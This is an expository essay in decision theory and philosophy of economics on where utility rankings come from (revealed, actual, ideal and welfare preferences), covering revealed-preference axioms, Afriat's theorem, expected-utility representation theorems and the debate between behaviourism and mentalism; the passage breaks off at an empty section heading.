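# Revealed, actual, ideal and welfare preferences as sources of utility

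## What utility measures, and four places it could come from

Utility is a number that represents an outcome's place in a ranking, with larger numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. Economists use utility to describe and predict what people buy. Decision theorists use it to work out how a rational person would choose under risk, and utilitarian philosophers use the word for what they want to maximise in the world. Designers of AI systems have a related task when they specify an objective for a machine to maximise. In each case, someone has to supply the ranking. It could come from what a person chooses, what she prefers, what she would prefer if she knew more, or what is good for her. These rankings often differ, and much of the confusion around utility comes from treating a number based on one as if it were based on another.

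### Outcomes, orderings and numbers

An outcome is one way things could turn out, and its description must include whatever the person cares about. Economists often rank bundles of goods instead, which can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter, so her preference is about the warmth or the shelter.

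A preference compares two outcomes from one person's point of view. In the usual notation, A ≻ B means "she prefers A to B", A ∼ B means "she is indifferent between them", and A ≽ B means "she prefers A or is indifferent". These comparisons form an ordering if they are complete (for any two outcomes, A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). People's preferences are not always complete. Even after thought, someone may have no answer when asked whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda.

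Suppose Maya can spend an evening scrolling on her phone (S), practising music (M), visiting a lonely neighbour (N) or sleeping early (Z). When she thinks it over, she ranks them M ≻ Z ≻ S ≻ N. A utility function u represents this ranking if, for any two options A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The numbers 10, 8, 4 and 0, for M, Z, S and N, represent her ranking. So do their squares, 100, 64, 16 and 0, and any other numbers in the same order. Utility of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information, not the size of the gaps between them.

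With *cardinal* utility, the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers matter too. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. A cardinal utility function u can therefore be replaced only by au + b, where a is positive. Doubling Maya's numbers and adding five gives 25, 21, 13 and 5. The gap between sleep and scrolling is still twice the gap between music and sleep (4 and 2 before, 8 and 4 after). Squaring the original numbers changes this ratio, because the two gaps become 48 and 36.

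The difference appears when Maya chooses between Z for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of M and a 30% chance of N. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On the first list, the gamble has an expected utility of 7, less than the 8 for Z. On the squared list, it has an expected utility of 70, more than the 64 for Z. Both lists rank the evenings in the same order but rank this gamble differently, so at most one of them can fit Maya's preferences between gambles. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, is cardinal because its numbers must fit a person's preferences between gambles as well as between certainties. A representation theorem proves that such numbers exist if the person's preferences meet certain conditions.

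### From usefulness to a representation of preference

In plain English "utility" means usefulness, and the word came into moral philosophy with roughly that sense. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, used it for a property of objects. In *Utility*, the philosopher and former economist John Broome (1991) quotes Bentham as saying that an object has utility when it "tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" for the party concerned. On that definition, Maya's piano has utility because it helps to make her happy. The utility is a property of the piano, and her happiness is what the piano is useful for.

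The word soon came to mean the effect rather than the cause. Bentham himself began this shift by also speaking of a "principle of utility", under which we judge actions by the happiness they tend to produce. According to *Utility*, an encyclopedia history of the term, he regretted late in life having chosen the word. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons used "utility" to mean the pleasure that using a thing brings, together with the pain it prevents. Ten years later Francis Edgeworth hoped for a "hedonimeter" to measure such pleasure.

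Nobody built one, and around the turn of the century Vilfredo Pareto concluded that economists should stop comparing amounts of pleasure and ask only which things a person ranks above which. Economists had assumed that someone prefers X to Y because X would give her more utility. Pareto's argument led them to take her preference as basic and treat utility as a way of representing it. He also coined the word "ophelimity" for the economists' concept, but it never replaced "utility". In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen proposed to do without cardinal utility altogether, though they still thought of preferences as states of mind. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed to define preferences by choice.

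Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to construct cardinal utilities from preferences under risk, without appealing to quantities of pleasure. The usual history therefore runs from cardinal to ordinal utility and back to a new kind of cardinal utility. Moscati (2011), in *On the Notion of Measurement in Utility Theory*, thinks these two categories are not enough. He adds a third form of utility, which corresponds to an older idea of measurement as finding the ratio between an object and a unit, and places the economists of the 1870s in this category.

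### Broome's complaint and Sen's reply

By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had given a technical definition to "utility", a word that already had a moral meaning. Broome complained in 1991 that they were using it in both senses, and he repeats the complaint at length in *Lessons from economics*. Welfare economists write the value of a state of society as a function of people's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ). They call W utilitarian if it is a simple sum, and since utilitarians add up wellbeing, uᵢ here must mean how well person i's life is going. In consumer theory and game theory, uᵢ is the value of any function that represents person i's preferences. In this sense she maximises utility whatever she wants, even if she wants to ruin herself for a cause.

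An economist who moves from the technical sense of utility to the moral one assumes that whatever a person prefers is better for her. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives his own tooth-brushing as a counterexample. He brushes thoroughly twice a day because he believes this protects his teeth, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him. He uses "better for" to cover anything that makes a person's life go better, including fun, rather than in the narrow sense in which cabbage is better for you than cake.

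Amartya Sen replied to Broome within the year in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology* (Sen 1991), and Broome answered him in *A Reply to Sen* (Broome 1991). In books from before and after the exchange, Sen allows "utility" several senses even within moral theory. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, notes that in 1985 Sen gives happiness and the fulfilment of desire as meanings that utilitarians have attached to the word, and that in 1999 he adds some representation of a person's choices. Benicourt disputes this history, quoting Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick to argue that all three took happiness as their standard, rather than the fulfilment of desire. She also shows that an earlier economist, A. C. Pigou, had the same worry as Broome. Pigou observed that what a person will pay for a thing measures how strongly she desires it, which may differ from the satisfaction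 she gets from it. He thought "utility" blurred the two, and preferred the word "desiredness".

Broome thinks the double use is most harmful when risk is involved. Expected utility theorists assign numbers so that one unit of utility for certain ranks equally with an even chance of two units or none. But if the same numbers measure how good things are for a person, then a sure hour of some worthwhile activity is exactly as good for her as a coin toss between two hours and nothing. Many people would think the sure hour better, and Broome finds no support for the contrary view in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work. Kenneth Arrow had made the point in 1951. He wrote that one could take the square of a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as the scale and describe her as maximising the expected square root of it. Her behaviour would be the same under either description, so it cannot show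 which scale measures her welfare.

By contrast, John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, held that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express how much importance a person attaches to her various aims, and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks Harsanyi mistook a piece of jargon for an ordinary word. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that the charge of confusion assumes "wellbeing" already named an exact quantity that he could confuse with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves tentatively concludes that before the 1940s the word's meaning did not determine which of several ways to turn a ranking into a cardinal scale was the right one, so Harsanyi was free to settle its meaning by choosing one.

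Greaves's defence may succeed against Broome's point about risk. It does not answer his other point, because she starts from a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for the person and asks only how to space the numbers along it. An economist who has drawn a ranking from choices still needs a reason to think that it ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person. It is safer to reserve "utility" for the number and to state separately which ranking the number represents.

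### Maya's evening

Maya's utilities could come from four sources. The first is her considered judgement, which gave the order above. The other three are her choices, what she would prefer with more information, and her own welfare.

| Source of the ranking | Maya's order, best first | What a maximiser picks | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | S, M, Z, N | Scrolling | Her choices, and the options open to her each time |
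| Actual preference | M, Z, S, N | Music | Her choices, her statements, and other signs of her attitudes |
| Ideal preference | N, Z, M, S | The visit | The facts she lacks, and how she would respond to them |
| Welfare preference | Z, M, N, S | Sleep | An account of what makes her own life go well |

*Revealed preference* is the ranking that an observer infers from what a person chooses, or would choose, among the available options. Broome takes a version of it from economics books, on which preferring A to B means that you would choose A if you had the choice. He notes that this definition must be adjusted to allow for indifference, since someone who does not care which of two things she gets will still pick one. A diary of Maya's evenings also can't show everything she would choose, because on most nights the phone is within reach and she scrolls. To learn that she would choose sleep over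 the visit, an observer must find nights when she had neither phone nor piano, or guess.

Maya's *actual preference* is an attitude she has now, her own ranking of the outcomes given everything she is aware of. It can differ from what she chooses. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided that he should quit but gives in nearly every time he feels the urge. Which of his two desires is stronger depends on what "stronger" means. Jack usually acts on the desire to smoke, and he may feel it more intensely too, but he would rather satisfy the desire to stop, and Harsanyi counts this as his preference. The evidence for it is what Jack says, backed by what he does about it, such as seeking medical help. Similarly, Maya might show her considered ranking by complaining about the lost hours or asking a friend to keep her phone until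 morning.

*Ideal preference* is the ranking a person would have, or would want for her actual self, under improved conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which he prefers because he falsely believes it works best. If he knew the medical facts, he would prefer A, the best treatment. Harsanyi calls such preferences "informed" and says nobody can observe them, because they belong to a hypothetical situation. Maya does not know that her neighbour has no other visitors. If she knew, she would rank the visit first. She would also rank sleep above music, because if she stayed in tonight she would want to be rested enough to visit tomorrow. Theories of ideal preference differ over what the improved conditions should include.

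A *welfare preference* is a preference that counts towards how well the person's own life goes, as distinct from her preferences about everything else. The distinction is needed because people also care about others. Harsanyi gives the example of parents who make great sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. Similarly, Maya's informed ranking puts the visit first for the neighbour's sake, but she is short of sleep, and the visit drops to third if the evenings are ranked by how much they do for her. We need a theory of welfare, rather than more facts about the neighbour, to say which of her preferences bear on her own good. Harsanyi himself proposes to define both a person's utility and his "true interests" by informed preference. This is hard to reconcile with his insistence that altruism is real, because the parents' sacrifice would then count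 as serving their interests simply because they would still make it when fully informed.

Maya's choices rank the evenings in exactly the reverse of the order she would give them with full information, so there is no pair of evenings that all four rankings put in the same order. This means nobody can avoid the disagreement by using only the comparisons the four rankings share.

We can ask which ranking explains what Maya does, and which gives other people a reason to act for her. Her revealed ranking necessarily fits how she spends her evenings because it was derived from them, but it doesn't explain why she complains about those evenings or hands over her phone. A friend who could drive her to the neighbour's, hide the phone, or turn down the lights and leave has to answer the second question, and couldn't answer it from even a complete record of Maya's evenings so far.

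## How a utility function is built from choices

An observer who has only a record of someone's choices can assign utilities to her options if the choices do not conflict in certain ways. Economists worked out which conflicts prevent this for shopping, where prices and spending show what else a person could have bought. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did the same for gambles with known probabilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage did it for acts whose results depend on something uncertain, such as the weather. Their theorems establish that certain numbers fit a person's choices or preferences, but philosophers disagree about how much those numbers show about her mind.

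### Samuelson's axiom and Houthakker's

Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice. He thought utility had lost its value as a psychological concept, and he wanted a theory of the consumer without it. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, her purchase directly reveals a preference for x over y. If p is the list of prices and p·x is the cost of x at those prices (each quantity times its price, added up), then buying x at prices p reveals this preference whenever p·x ≥ p·y.

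Economists now call Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). It requires that if one purchase reveals a preference for x over a different bundle y, no other purchase reveals a preference for y over x.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a shopper buys one drink a day. On Monday tea costs 2, coffee 1 and cocoa 3, and she buys tea. This reveals a preference for tea over coffee but nothing about cocoa, which cost more than she spent. On Tuesday coffee costs 2, cocoa 1 and tea 3, and she buys coffee, revealing a preference for coffee over cocoa. On Wednesday cocoa costs 2, tea 1 and coffee 3, and she buys cocoa, revealing a preference for cocoa over tea. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea, so no assignment of numbers to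 the drinks can represent all three preferences.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker replaced the weak axiom with the strong axiom (SARP), which rules out cycles of any length among different bundles. He showed that a consumer who satisfies it behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. Samuelson conceded in the same year that his own weak axiom was not quite enough to guarantee this. He had begun the approach to do without utility, but by then he was describing it as a new foundation for utility theory.

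The strong axiom (SARP) is slightly too strict. Suppose that two goods each cost 1, and a shopper buys one unit of the first and three of the second one week, then three and one the next. Both bundles cost 4, so each purchase reveals a preference for the bundle she bought over the other. SARP counts this as a conflict, even though she may be indifferent between them. The generalised axiom (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982, allows for indifference. It counts a circle of revealed preferences as a violation only if at least one link is strict, meaning that the bundle she bought cost more than the one she passed over. A strict link is harder to explain as indifference, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the difference on more of something she likes.

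### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerns what a consumer would buy at every possible set of prices, and nobody has such a record. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem for finite lists of purchases. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function could have generated a dataset if and only if the dataset contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it. "Increasing" means that more goods are always better. Without some assumption of this sort, every dataset would be consistent with utility maximisation, since a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

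Afriat's method also produces the function. Number the purchases, and let xₜ be the bundle that the shopper bought at prices pₜ. Then look for a number Uₜ for each bundle, and a positive number λₜ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

These are Afriat's inequalities. Uₜ is the utility of the bundle, and λₜ plays the part of the utility of one more unit of money on occasion t. The last term is therefore the extra cost of xₛ on that occasion, converted into utility. If xₛ would have been cheaper than what she bought, the term is negative, so xₛ must have a lower utility. If xₛ would have been dearer, it may have a higher utility, but only up to a limit. Numbers that satisfy all the inequalities exist exactly when the data satisfy GARP, and a computer can find them by linear programming. The utility of any bundle x, whether or not she ever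 bought it, is then

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

For a bundle she bought, xₜ, the expression for purchase t equals Uₜ. The expressions for all other purchases are at least as large because of the inequalities, so U(xₜ) = Uₜ. Any other bundle she could have afforded on that occasion cost no more than xₜ, so its expression for purchase t is at most Uₜ. Its utility is the smallest of its expressions, so it too is at most Uₜ. Each time, therefore, she bought a bundle with the highest utility available to her.

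The function is also concave, which roughly means that the utility of a blend of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. This is not evidence that the shopper likes variety, because if any increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases at market prices, a concave one fits too. Such a list can therefore never show that she lacks a taste for variety. Other assumptions about her utility function do restrict which purchases are consistent with it, and Dziewulski and colleagues survey cases in which economists can test such an assumption by modifying GARP.

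### Two shoppers

Suppose the only goods are apples and bread, and write (1,2) for one apple and two loaves. The same notation works for prices.

| Prices | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2,1) | 4 | 5 |

Suppose a shopper buys (1,2) at the first prices and (2,1) at the second. Each time she spends 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4, so she reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other and violates even the weak axiom. Afriat's inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. They have no solution, because each bundle would need a lower utility than the other.

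Her neighbour makes the opposite purchases, (2,1) at the first prices and (1,2) at the second. She spends 4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 5. Since she could not have bought the other bundle for the same money either time, her purchases reveal no preference between the two. Her record satisfies GARP, but the inequalities don't determine the bundles' utilities. If both λs equal 1, the utilities can differ by up to 1 in either direction. Afriat's formula then gives different functions of the number of apples, a, and loaves, b, depending on which utilities the economist picks.

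| Constructed utility | Utility of (2,1) | Utility of (1,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of a + 2b − 3 and 2a + b − 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 3 | 0 | 1 |

All three functions fit everything she bought, but they differ on which bundle a friend should bring her, and her purchases don't show which function is right. More purchases at other prices would narrow the range of functions that fit, but the economist would still have to choose among the remaining ones on some other basis.

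### Measuring inconsistency

The first shopper fails the test, but a single slip could be enough to fail it. In 1972 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious a failure is. Each of the shopper's budgets is reduced to a fraction e of what she spent, and a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that she could have bought with the reduced sum. The index is the largest e for which the data satisfy GARP, so a consistent record scores 1. The first shopper spent 5 on one bundle when 4 would have bought another that she elsewhere picked over it. This conflict lasts as long as e × 5 is more than 4, so her index is 0.8, meaning that she wasted about a fifth of her money.

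The index is one number for a whole record, so it doesn't show which purchases caused the violations. In 1985, Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks suggested that economists look instead for the largest consistent part of the record. For the first shopper, this is one purchase out of two. But their method throws out a purchase however small the violation is.

A good score also means little if someone choosing at random would do as well. Suppose a person spends 5 at each of the two sets of prices above and picks a random point on each budget line. The lines cross where she buys 5/3 of each good. Her two choices conflict only if each falls on the part of its line that lies inside the other budget, which is a third of the line. The chance that both do is 1/9, so she passes GARP eight times out of nine, which makes two purchases a very weak test. Twenty-five budget lines give 300 pairs of choices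 that could conflict, and longer circles are possible too, so a random chooser has hardly any chance of avoiding every conflict.

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a test of that size on 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch households. Each participant made 25 decisions online, each time choosing a point on a graphed budget line to divide a payoff between two accounts. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the money in that account counted. The budget lines varied at random, which changed the price of money in one account relative to the other. The efficiency index averaged about 0.88, compared with about 0.66 for simulated participants who chose at random. Scores varied widely between participants, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth.

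On average, people's choices were much more consistent than random ones, although removing the conflicts would have meant shrinking their budgets by about 12 percent. The link with wealth suggests that the index reflects how well people make decisions outside the experiment, at least in part, but a correlation can't show that inconsistency makes them poorer.

A perfect score is also compatible with foolish choices. Someone who always puts everything into the first account satisfies GARP, because she maximises the money in that account. Yet when a budget line offers 50 in the first account or 100 in the second, she takes an even chance of 50 over an even chance of 100. Choi and his colleagues therefore tested each person's choices together with their mirror image, with the two accounts swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about money, because the accounts are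 equally likely to pay out. The mirror image of this decision is a choice of 50 in the second account when 100 in the first was available. Each choice would have cost half the budget in the other problem, so the index for the pair falls from 1 to 0.5. This test relies on a view about what should matter to the participants, which is not part of GARP.

### Utilities from gambles

Afriat's numbers are only ordinal, even in an experiment about risky accounts, because GARP treats money in each account as if it were a separate good. To find out how far apart a person's utilities are, von Neumann and Morgenstern used her preferences between lotteries. Write {pA, (1−p)C} for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four axioms for these preferences. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries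 as well as outcomes. The others are:

- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ∼ {pA, (1−p)C}.
- **Independence.** A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}, for any C and any p above zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique once someone has chosen a zero and a unit.

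Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. An economist can assign a utility of 1 to Maya's evening of music and 0 to the visit to her neighbour. The economist then offers her a choice between an early night and a gamble that gives her either the music or the visit, and varies the probability of music until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 0.7, the early night has the same expected utility as the gamble, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Economists call this procedure a standard gamble. On a scale from 0 to 10, the early night gets 7, so neither of the earlier lists of Maya's utilities matches her choices.

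Independence then extends the measurement to other lotteries. Suppose someone offers Maya a coin toss between the early night and the visit. Because she is indifferent between the early night and the 0.7 gamble, independence lets her replace the early night with that gamble. The coin toss becomes a 0.35 chance of music and a 0.65 chance of the visit, so she should prefer it to a 0.3 chance of music with the visit otherwise. The proof of the theorem repeats this substitution until every lottery is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Between any two lotteries, she should then prefer the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

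Both axioms have critics. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, to gain ten dollars, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a tiny risk of death for that gain.

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais raised a more serious challenge to independence. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows.

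| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L₂ | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because L₂ is certain, and L₃ to L₄ because they might well get nothing either way. No utilities fit both preferences. If L₂ has a higher expected utility than L₁, then after subtracting what tickets 35 to 100 contribute to both, 0.34u($2400) is greater than 0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0). If L₃ has a higher expected utility than L₄, the same subtraction gives the reverse inequality. We could remove the conflict by treating "nothing, having turned down a sure $2400" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", but this raises the problem of when two options count as the same. Otherwise we must conclude either that these people are irrational or that independence isn't a requirement of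 rationality.

### What Savage adds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries specify the probability of each outcome, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to judge the weather for herself. Savage's 1954 theorem derives both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Savage begins with *states*, the ways the world might be that she can't control, and treats an *act* as an assignment of an outcome to each state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella results in a wet, miserable walk if it rains and a comfortable one if it doesn't.

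If you would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, and don't otherwise care how the coin lands, you presumably think heads is more likely. Savage turns this into a definition of comparative belief: a person thinks one event is more likely than another if she would rather stake a prize on it. Several of his axioms keep this definition consistent. One rules out staking a small prize on rain but a large one on dry weather. Another, the sure-thing principle, plays the same role as the independence axiom. It requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, a person's preference between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is.

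These comparisons only put events in order. To get numerical probabilities, Savage assumes that the agent can divide the possible states as finely as necessary. For example, a wheel might have 100 slices that she regards as equally likely. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on any 29 slices, but would rather stake it on any 31 slices than on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.29 and 0.31. Finer slices narrow the range. When all of Savage's axioms hold, her ranking of acts matches their expected utilities under exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

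Savage's theorem requires preferences over all acts, which include every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One such act gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could choose this act, so a record of choices can't show where it ranks. Savage therefore builds the utility function from preferences, only some of which choices could reveal.

### What the uniqueness clauses establish

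The probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem are unique only among descriptions in which the person maximises expected utility and an outcome has the same utility in every state. Other kinds of description may also fit her choices, so the theorem does not show that these probabilities and utilities are her real degrees of belief and strengths of desire.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems don't allow for people whose utilities vary with the state. Suppose Savage's method assigns a woman a probability of 1/2 for rain and a utility of 12 for a prize. If she actually enjoys everything more in the rain, her probability for rain might be 1/4, and the prize might have a utility of 24 in the rain and 8 in dry weather. On either description, winning the prize in a given state adds 6 to an act's expected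 utility (1/2 × 12, 1/4 × 24 or 3/4 × 8). If all her other utilities are also doubled in the rain and cut by a third in dry weather, the ranking of acts stays the same.

Lyle Zynda questions the other assumption in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), pointing out that preferences that satisfy the axioms are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the person maximises expected utility. For example, suppose that her degree of belief in each event with probability p is b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. Heads and tails on a fair coin then get 5.5 each. These add up to 11, more than the 10 for a certainty, so b is not additive as a probability must be. If she ranks acts by adding up (b − 1) × u across the states, the total is always nine times the expected utility,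 so her preferences are exactly the same as if she maximised expected utility.

Perhaps these descriptions attribute different beliefs to her, or perhaps they are two notations for the same beliefs, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends Zynda's example and argues that without an answer we don't know what it means to describe someone's beliefs by probabilities. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda accepts as real only what all the descriptions have in common. On this view it can be a fact that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need facts about how much more likely she thinks one thing is than another. You would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an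 alien and Dick Cheney being one. How much more likely you think one option is than the other helps to explain why you hesitate only in the second case.

### Whether the numbers define belief and desire

Meacham and Weisberg conclude more broadly that we can't learn from the theorems what belief and desire are. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it a human teller. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

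Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem alone can't rule out this case. Anyone who says that preferences and desires can't differ so completely is adding an assumption about how minds work. If the assumption is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. People fall into Allais's pattern, and some will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2295 computer. Meacham and Weisberg answer the defense that actual people approximate the theory by citing rivals, such as cumulative prospect theory, that predict human preferences better. They also find no evidence for the weaker claim that the numbers *would* describe our beliefs and desires if our preferences satisfied the axioms, because nobody has studied people whose preferences do.

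The alternative is to make the link true by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Actual people then have no utilities, because their preferences violate the axioms. Anyone who did satisfy the axioms would maximise expected utility automatically, so advising her to do so would be pointless.

The same gap weakens a popular argument for maximising expected utility. The argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximising expected utility, and that we therefore ought to maximise it. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the fine whisky in front of him, but prefers to pour it down the sink. If the rest of his preferences match those of a puritan who does maximise expected utility, Jones satisfies every axiom even though he does not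 maximise his own expected utility.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, accept that the probabilities and utilities need not match a person's actual beliefs and desires, but argue that inference to the best explanation favours the expected utility representation. If someone's preferences among a vast range of acts fit one set of probabilities and utilities, the simplest explanation is that she has beliefs and desires of roughly those strengths and acts on them. Holmes's injury would be a strange coincidence, and the rule that subtracts 1 from each degree of belief seems needlessly roundabout.

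## Whether revealed preference can guide choice or only describe it

Steele and Stefánsson treat fitted utilities as evidence of the beliefs and desires behind a person's choices. Many economists think they can leave those beliefs and desires out, because in their models a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. Most philosophers of economics reject this view, although a few have recently defended it. The dispute matters because an economist might use a utility function to forecast new choices, explain old ones, or advise the person choosing, and a function that works well for one of these purposes may be no help with another.

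### Three claims under one name

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three things that people call revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme, running from Samuelson through Houthakker to Afriat, that has produced methods for turning choice data into utility functions. The second is the thesis that economists should use only choice data as evidence, and ignore what people say about themselves and what psychologists and neuroscientists measure. The third is the thesis that preferring X to Y just means that one would choose X in certain circumstances where Y was also available. Beck calls this third thesis behaviourism, and points out that it covers only the economist's technical term. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and be describing her state of mind.

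Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define the opposing view, mentalism, as holding that the mental states in social-scientific theories are real phenomena, on a par with electrons in physics. Economists can use Afriat's method on either view, but the thesis about evidence gets much of its support from behaviourism. A full record of Maya's choices is all the evidence anyone could need if her preferences are patterns in those choices, but her complaints about lost evenings are evidence too if her preferences are states of mind.

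Behaviourism is attractive partly because it lets economists ignore psychology. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and careful calculation, and that psychologists disagree about how these work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, the same model fits any creature that chooses consistently. Beck replies that mentalists can have this advantage too if they are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. A functionalist can ascribe preferences to Maya and to a pigeon without knowing how either brain works. The models' wide reach therefore doesn't favour behaviourism over this kind of mentalism, and behaviourists still have to answer the objections to their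 view.

### What Sam thought she was eating

In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that she likes wasabi will expect her to do it again. But if Sam had known what the paste was, she would have chosen differently with the same preferences, so her choice reveals her preference only to someone who knows what she believed. Economic models of uncertainty likewise represent a person's beliefs and preferences by separate functions and derive her choice from both.

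Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to refer to agents' beliefs, but only to describe the options. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to be consistent with what the agent believes about her actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other, and to include any feature she perceives that would affect her choice. On this account, Sam chose to eat what she took to be avocado, and her preferences are the patterns in her choices among options described in this way. The economist still makes no claim about what motivates her.

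In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz doubts that the condition about beliefs is strong enough. Suppose you know that one of two cups holds water and the other petrol, but you mistake which is which and pick up the petrol. "Taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" both seem consistent with your beliefs about your options, yet you don't prefer petrol. Beliefs also come in degrees. If you only suspect that an apple is made of wax, whether you reach for it depends on how confident you are and how much you would mind being wrong. Savage's theory can represent this by treating your act as yielding an apple in some states and a piece of wax in others. But to work out which outcome belongs to which state, an observer must describe the act in a way that fits every state, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", and this requires her to know how the situation looks to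 you.

Beck himself objects to the condition about features that make a difference. He asks why an economist should include these features and leave out the rest, and thinks the natural answer is that the agent's preferences respond only to these. If so, an economist who follows Thoma's rule is in effect collecting information about motives. Thoma could answer that an observer can discover which features matter without knowing why. By comparing mornings with and without meetings, the observer might find that a colleague drinks tea before meetings, but never learn whether the reason is nerves, superstition or an office rule.

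The colleague's beliefs are harder to leave out, because she will drink coffee on the morning of a meeting she has forgotten. Two people who walk into the same café may also have chosen from different sets of options, if one of them wrongly believes that the better café next door is closed. An observer could not learn this just by watching them enter. The philosopher Francesco Guala, whom Beck quotes, thinks that a behaviourist who includes beliefs has brought back the psychological concepts she wanted to eliminate. He seems right about the thesis on evidence, since what people say they believe now counts as data. A modest behaviourism about preferences could survive, but only by relying on mentalism about beliefs.

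### Whether a preference can cause a choice

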